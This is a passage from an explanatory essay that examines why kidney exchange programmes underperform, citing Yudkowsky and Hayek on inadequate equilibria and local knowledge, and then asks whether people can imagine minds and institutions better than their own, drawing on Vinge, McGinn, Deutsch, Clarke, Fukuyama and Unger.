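| Median hospital (9 donors a year) | 0.16 |
| Largest single hospital (109 donors a year) | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | 0.51 |
| A platform twice that size | 0.55 |

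If every exchange had been as efficient as the National Kidney Registry, there would have been about 500 more transplants a year. This estimate is uncertain because nobody records how many pairs each hospital could have entered, so the researchers inferred it from the number of transplants the hospital performed. Their cautious estimate is 240 more transplants a year, which would still raise the actual total by 30 per cent. Both figures leave out any improvement the registry itself could make, since it is only the best existing platform.

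Exchange has grown since then. It accounted for about 15 per cent of American transplants from living donors when Agarwal and colleagues were writing, and *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* puts its share of adult transplants from living donors at one fifth in 2021. The National Kidney Registry says it arranged 1,744 transplants in 2024, but a report from the registry (2024) shows that its totals include direct donations and vouchers as well as swaps. Neither figure measures how many transplants fragmentation still prevents. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, records that 3,743 American adults died while on the waiting list in 2024 and another 4,901 became too ill for a transplant.

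### Why known improvements go unused

The owners of the Indian cotton mills often hadn't heard of better methods, but hospitals and governments have known about national kidney exchange for years, so a lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for the missing transplants.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that a society can leave an obvious problem unsolved because nobody who could fix it would gain by doing so. He gives three main causes. The people who make a decision may not benefit from it, the people who know the answer may be unable to prove it to those in charge, or several groups may have to change at once because any that changes alone loses. In one of his examples, American hospitals gave babies an intravenous feed that damaged their livers, although doctors in Europe had a safer one.

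The economist Friedrich Hayek gave reasons to be more cautious. In a 1945 essay he argued that much useful knowledge consists of local facts, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is reliable, and that no central planner can collect it all. In later work he argued that customs and laws also contain knowledge, because groups with useful rules prospered and other groups copied those rules. A rule may therefore serve a purpose that nobody can explain. This resembles Alchian's argument about firms and has the same weakness, since a bad rule can last for centuries if nothing better competes with it. Hayek didn't oppose all reform, but he distrusted anyone who wanted to redesign a whole society at once.

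Kidney exchange fits Yudkowsky's first cause. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a transplant is worth more than $1 million to society, mostly because the patient lives longer and no longer needs dialysis. The hospital receives $100,000 to $160,000, from which it must pay for the operation. The National Kidney Registry charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also paid for extra tests and paperwork. These costs are small compared with a transplant's value to society but large enough to discourage a hospital.

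Yet the case doesn't fit his account completely. The US government pays for most dialysis, and a transplant saves it about $270,000 per patient. It could have covered the hospitals' fees and still saved money. His account explains why it hadn't only if we add that the officials responsible don't personally receive the savings. That may be true, but an account is hard to refute if we can always add another person with the wrong incentives.

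Kidney exchange exists because a few academics and surgeons fixed part of the problem. They succeeded where the change helped the hospitals that adopted it, since a swap provides kidneys for a hospital's own patients. Progress was much slower where the benefits went to patients in other hospitals. The same seems to have happened with used cars, where a more efficient rule would have made buyers worse off.

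Hayek's argument about local knowledge has some support. Britain has a single national scheme, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* says that only 72 per cent of the transplants the scheme identifies go ahead. Doctors who know a patient and donor well may be able to predict some failures that a central computer misses. But local knowledge can't explain most of the American losses. The national platforms let doctors specify which donors they will accept, and also let them refuse any proposed match. Donors on the platforms were about as healthy as those in hospital exchanges, and patients spent only about two months longer on dialysis, partly because they were harder to match.

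The reformers also didn't foresee everything. They first assumed that a hospital would enter either all of its patients or none, and the early platforms relied mostly on swaps before chains became the main method. If a government had forced every hospital into one rigid system in 2004, surgeons might have had less freedom to experiment with chains. The reformers worked within the existing ban on buying organs, which probably made their system much easier for the public to accept.

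Hayek's best-known idea, that people learn from prices how valuable something is to strangers, also suggests a remedy. Kidney exchange has no prices, so a hospital has little reason to care that its type O donor could save someone in another city. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms give hospitals points according to how many extra transplants each patient or donor makes possible. A hospital would earn about 1.34 points for an easily matched pair with a type O donor, although the pair's own patient has only an 80 per cent chance of a transplant. It could then spend the points on transplants for its other patients. The points would work much like a price without anyone paying for a kidney, so Hayek's reasoning here supports a reform that Yudkowsky would presumably welcome.

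Germany's law on kidney donation is an example of an inherited rule that outlasted its usefulness. To prevent people from selling their kidneys, it let them donate only to someone close to them, as Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Bundestags-Beschluss* explains. The aim was sensible, but the rule also prevented swaps between strangers, in which neither side would be paid. In May 2026, more than 20 years after Roth, Sönmez and Ünver published their design, the upper house of parliament approved a law that allows swaps and anonymous donations, dpa-AFX's *Neuregelungen für mehr Nierenspenden in Deutschland* (2026) reported. At the end of 2025, 6,200 patients were waiting for a kidney.

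The new types of donation should begin in about three years, under a central organisation. *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany* warns that central organisation may not prevent the American problem. In its simulations, transplant centres could gain by keeping some pairs out of the national programme, and doing so reduced the total number of transplants. Allowing three-way swaps and anonymous donors made full participation more attractive, and the German law permits both.

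## Whether people can conceive of better minds and institutions

In 2000 hardly any kidney patients complained about the lack of donation chains, because hardly anyone had thought of them. A field can look close to its limit merely because its members can't imagine anything better, and perhaps human performance in general looks close to its ceiling for the same reason. This is hard to test, since nobody can list the ideas that people have failed to have. But philosophers have argued about which ideas a human mind could have, and experts have left a long record of declaring things impossible.

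### A character smarter than the author

Early in his career, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of portraying a mind better than our own. After publishing a story called "Bookworm, Run!", he thought the important sequel would be about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. He tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

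Authors can make a character seem smarter than themselves. They can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, or invent a crime and let the detective deduce what the author already knew. These tricks produce a character who thinks faster or knows more than the author, but not one who has an insight the author could never have had.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made a similar distinction between kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is like a human mind running faster, while "strong superhumanity" is better in some deeper way that Vinge found hard to specify. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He also wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful predictions soon led to minds they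 couldn't understand. Although he couldn't say what such minds would think, he did suggest some ways they might be better, such as communicating much faster than speech allows and copying or merging parts of themselves.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky named this difficulty after Vinge, but he argues that people can still know a good deal about a better mind. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but surer of how the game will end.

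This differs from ordinary randomness, as the essay shows with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations of both programs on any single turn, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose you give moves that look like blunders a total probability of 5 per cent on each turn. Over 40 turns RandomBlue will play about two of them, and it has only a 13 per cent chance of playing none. Most will be real blunders because they were picked at random, whereas a move by Deep Blue that looks like a blunder is probably good for a reason you missed.

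The unpredictability has limits. In noughts and crosses everyone can learn perfect play, so no player can surprise an expert with a better move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice who can't imagine a chess program's moves still knows that it won't knock the board over. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, but this still allows many correct predictions. For example, top grandmasters choose the move an engine ranks first in roughly half of all positions.

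People can therefore often describe what a better mind would achieve without knowing how it would do it. Go professionals guessed roughly how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player, although they couldn't find the perfect player's moves. A meteorologist can say what a useful 14-day forecast would look like without being able to make one. This is easiest in fields that measure performance on a scale extending beyond the current best, and much harder in a field like philosophy. But people can sometimes recognise a better idea that they couldn't have produced, as when a mathematician checks a proof he could never have found.

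Yudkowsky's argument starts from a player we already know to be stronger. We trust Deep Blue to beat an amateur because of its design and its record, while a merely possible mind has no record. If such a mind could exist, we should expect to be unable to picture its methods, but that inability doesn't give us a reason to think it could exist.

### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that there are some truths people can never learn. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that property. Armadillos, for example, are closed to arithmetic. He argues that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, though he is sure that the property exists and is natural.

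He argues that people can't find it by examining their own experience, which doesn't show them how experience depends on the brain. He argues that they can't find it by studying the brain through their senses either, because the senses present only things in space, and he thinks no arrangement of such things could make the link intelligible. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't observe, but McGinn thinks they do so by extending what they can observe, as when they conceive of a molecule as a very small object. Extending observations of the brain would only give them more facts about things in space.

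McGinn thinks more intelligence would not help, because a person with much larger frontal lobes would still form concepts in the same ways. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Too hard for our kind of mind* in the London Review of Books, summarises the diagnosis as being "smart in the wrong way". McGinn leaves open whether a very different mind could solve the problem. People face a biological limit if such a mind could solve it, but a task limit if no possible mind could, in which case the best philosophers may already have reached it.

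At the crucial step, McGinn asks readers to imagine something observable in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He therefore treats a failure of imagination as evidence. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the whole thesis is an intuition, as McGinn acknowledges, and not properly an argument.

John Locke made a similar claim about matter in the 17th century. He argued that people's ideas of matter depend so heavily on their senses that the true science of it would always be beyond them. McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong, and that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either the senses or introspection. If people can already form some concepts in another way, McGinn needs to explain why they could never do the same for consciousness.

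### Limited only by speed and memory

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, denies that any truths are closed to human minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

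Deutsch's reply draws partly on Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described a simple machine that, with enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A person can follow the same steps, so Deutsch concludes that brains lack only speed and memory, and people can add both with paper and computers. He also thinks that saying only superhumans could understand the explanation of some truth is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

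The hardware argument is weaker than it seems, because a universal computer can run any program, but someone has to find the program first. Similarly, a person might be able to follow a better mind's reasoning line by line without being able to come up with it, or even understand its purpose. One reader in the forum discussion points out that as a small child he could have learned every symbol manipulation in elementary logic without knowing why he was doing it.

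Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't fill this gap, because something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural, as arithmetic is for armadillos. He could reply that humans have crossed a threshold that armadillos haven't, and he may be right, but nobody has proved a theorem about explanations comparable to Turing's about computation.

Deutsch defends a very strong version of the claim in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel. Patel says that more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level of literacy and may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that, except for people with brain damage, the obstacle is "software", meaning knowledge, culture and what a person wants to learn. If so, universality is compatible with enormous differences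 in what people achieve, so it can't show that the best people are close to any limit on performance.

Even if Deutsch is right, a faster mind could do far more than any human. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) considers a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times biological speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four years of thought would take about three and a half hours. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day would equal about 900 years of uninterrupted work. The advantage would be smaller in fields that depend on experiments. To the mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a month-long wait for a drug trial would feel like more than 800 years.

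Deutsch concedes that speed has limits too, because some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> trips. A computer checking a billion a second would need 140 trillion years to check them all, and one a million times faster would still need 140 million years. But in 2006 mathematicians announced the shortest route through 85,900 points. They found it by ruling out nearly all the alternatives without examining each one. A better method can therefore help much more than a millionfold increase in speed. A faster mind would presumably also find better methods sooner.

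Deutsch thinks that animals can't create explanations at any speed, so Vinge's dog is not a counterexample to his view. Vinge and Deutsch disagree about whether any mind could be to humans what humans are to dogs, but they agree that a human mind running a million times faster would be extraordinarily powerful.

### Brains with tools and colleagues

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, take a position between McGinn's and Deutsch's. They argue that McGinn confuses being unable to form a correct theory with being unable to grasp one intuitively. For example, hardly anyone claims to be able to picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but simple arithmetic gives the number of its corners and edges. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and the number doubles with each dimension, so a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge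 joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

Quantum mechanics is a more important example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, even though Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and his co-authors conclude that feeling baffled by consciousness is very weak evidence that scientists will never have a correct theory of it. Intuition can also improve. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space, and physicists gradually develop a feel for quantum effects through calculation and analogy.

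They also object to judging people by what a lone brain can do. People can't see ultraviolet light but have built instruments that detect it. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. They imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have decided that creatures whose brains evolved to handle slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. People with essentially the same brains later understood it with the help of mathematics, instruments and one another.

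This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know where human understanding must stop. But it relies on successes, and a list of things people have come to understand would never include an idea permanently beyond human reach. Boudry and colleagues also say that anyone who believes in closed truths should show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could show either that or that some combination will always help.

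They expect progress to slow gradually near any limit rather than stop suddenly, with each step taking more effort than the last. That fits the burden of knowledge in mathematics. But people can run out of money or die before they finish the next step, so the slowdown may amount to a ceiling in practice. Tools can also extend what people can prove or predict without extending what they understand. For example, mathematicians had the machine proof about the Navier–Stokes equations before they had learned much from it.

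### Experts who said it could not be done

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, a crucial fact is still unknown, and the expert assumes that no such fact will emerge.

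His examples of failed nerve include the chemist Alexander Bickerton, who in 1926 dismissed the idea of shooting something at the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. The explosive couldn't even lift itself, he concluded. Both figures were about right, but a rocket doesn't have to lift all its fuel out of the Earth's gravity, because it burns the fuel on the way. By an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903, the ratio of a rocket's starting weight to its final weight must be

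e<sup>v/u</sup>,

where v is the speed it has to reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. With v at 11.2 kilometres a second and u at 3, the rocket must start about 42 times as heavy as it finishes. Air resistance and gravity make the task harder, but not impossible. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959.

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could measure the distances and movements of the stars but would never learn their chemical composition. He assumed they would need a sample and failed to imagine another method. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, so astronomers could identify the elements in a star from its light alone. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped such lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody knew what they meant.

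Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, thought it "more probable than not" that before the end of the century someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any person. Neither prediction came true, though Good's was more cautious, so his error counts for less.

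Famous cases in which experts wrongly called something impossible can't show how often experts make that mistake, because correct predictions get less attention. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or methods of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compasses. The Academy had no general proof that either was impossible, but many people had tried and failed for a long time. Physicists later established the conservation of energy, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible. In sports, some of the limits that forecasters predicted held and others didn't.

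### The final form of government

Claims about the limits of institutions are harder to check. In "The End of History?" (1989), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that Western liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government". He meant that fascism and communism had failed as rivals and that no other idea seemed able to replace liberal democracy, not that wars would stop or that every country would soon become democratic. In a book three years later, he added that people could no longer picture a world both essentially different from their own and better. He admitted that earlier ages had thought the same of themselves, but said his own had reached that conclusion after trying the alternatives.

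The last point makes his argument stronger than an appeal to imagination alone. But the failure of two rival systems is poor evidence about untried ones. Fukuyama's claim also concerns the basic principles of government, so it is compatible with much better institutions within a democracy. Germany, for example, remained a democracy when it allowed kidney swaps.

The Brazilian philosopher Roberto Unger argued almost the opposite in *False Necessity* (1987). He thinks societies mistake their institutions for the only workable ones, when many are settlements of old political fights. People speak of "the market economy" as if it came with one set of rules, although property, credit and employment could work in many ways. He thinks networks of small, flexible workshops, for example, lost ground to mass production partly because governments and laws favoured large firms.

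Unger makes a good case that existing institutions are not the only possible ones, but this doesn't show that better ones are available. Most changes to a complicated system probably make it worse, and Hayek warned that an old rule may serve a purpose nobody can explain. Unger's own proposals, such as public funds that lend capital temporarily to groups of workers, remain almost untested.

The history of the randomised trial supports him better than his own proposals do. A doctor in 1800 who wanted better medicine would probably have asked for better drugs, not for a rule that decides by lot who receives them, though such a rule needs no equipment beyond a coin. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont had suggested something similar in a book published in 1648, challenging other doctors to divide several hundred patients by lot, bleed only one half, and compare the number of funerals.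 No doctor is known to have accepted, and bloodletting remained common for another two centuries.

Van Helmont lacked a theory of chance and an organisation willing to act on the result. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher explained how random assignment lets researchers calculate how often luck alone would produce a given difference. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in patients with tuberculosis. After six months, 4 of the 55 who received it had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who didn't. Luck would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred trials. From 1962, three centuries after van Helmont's challenge, American law required drug companies to provide controlled studies before they could sell a new drug.

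Geoff Mulgan, a former adviser to the British government, thinks people have become worse at this kind of invention. In *The Imaginary Crisis* (2020) he argues that they can easily picture ecological disaster or new technology but struggle to describe how welfare, schools or democracy could be better a generation from now. He partly blames universities, which reward academics more for analysing existing societies than for designing new ones, and political parties, which no longer do much long-term thinking.

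Mulgan has no measure of social imagination over time, and the past may look more inventive than it was because people remember the ideas that succeeded. But if he is right even about the present, another possible reason liberal democracy has no convincing rival, as Fukuyama observed, is that hardly anyone is trying to design one.

### How much a failure of imagination proves

A simple formula shows how much such failures should count. Suppose that people would have had a chance d of thinking of something better if it existed, and that they could not have found anything better if it didn't. After they fail to think of anything,

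odds that something better exists = earlier odds × (1 − d).

If the idea had an even chance of existing and people had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it if it existed, their failure lowers the probability that it exists from 50 to 47 per cent. If they had an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls to 17 per cent. A failed search is therefore strong evidence against the idea's existence only if the search was likely to find it. Fukuyama and Mulgan in effect disagree about how likely that was, since Fukuyama thinks people have searched seriously for alternatives and Mulgan thinks they have mostly stopped.

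If minds far better than our own are possible, the chance d that we could imagine them is probably close to zero. Vinge and Yudkowsky give good reasons why we would be unable to picture their methods. Our failure to imagine such minds is therefore very weak evidence that human intelligence is near the highest possible. It is not evidence that better minds are possible, because the chance of failing to imagine them is 1 − d if they are possible and 1 if they are not.
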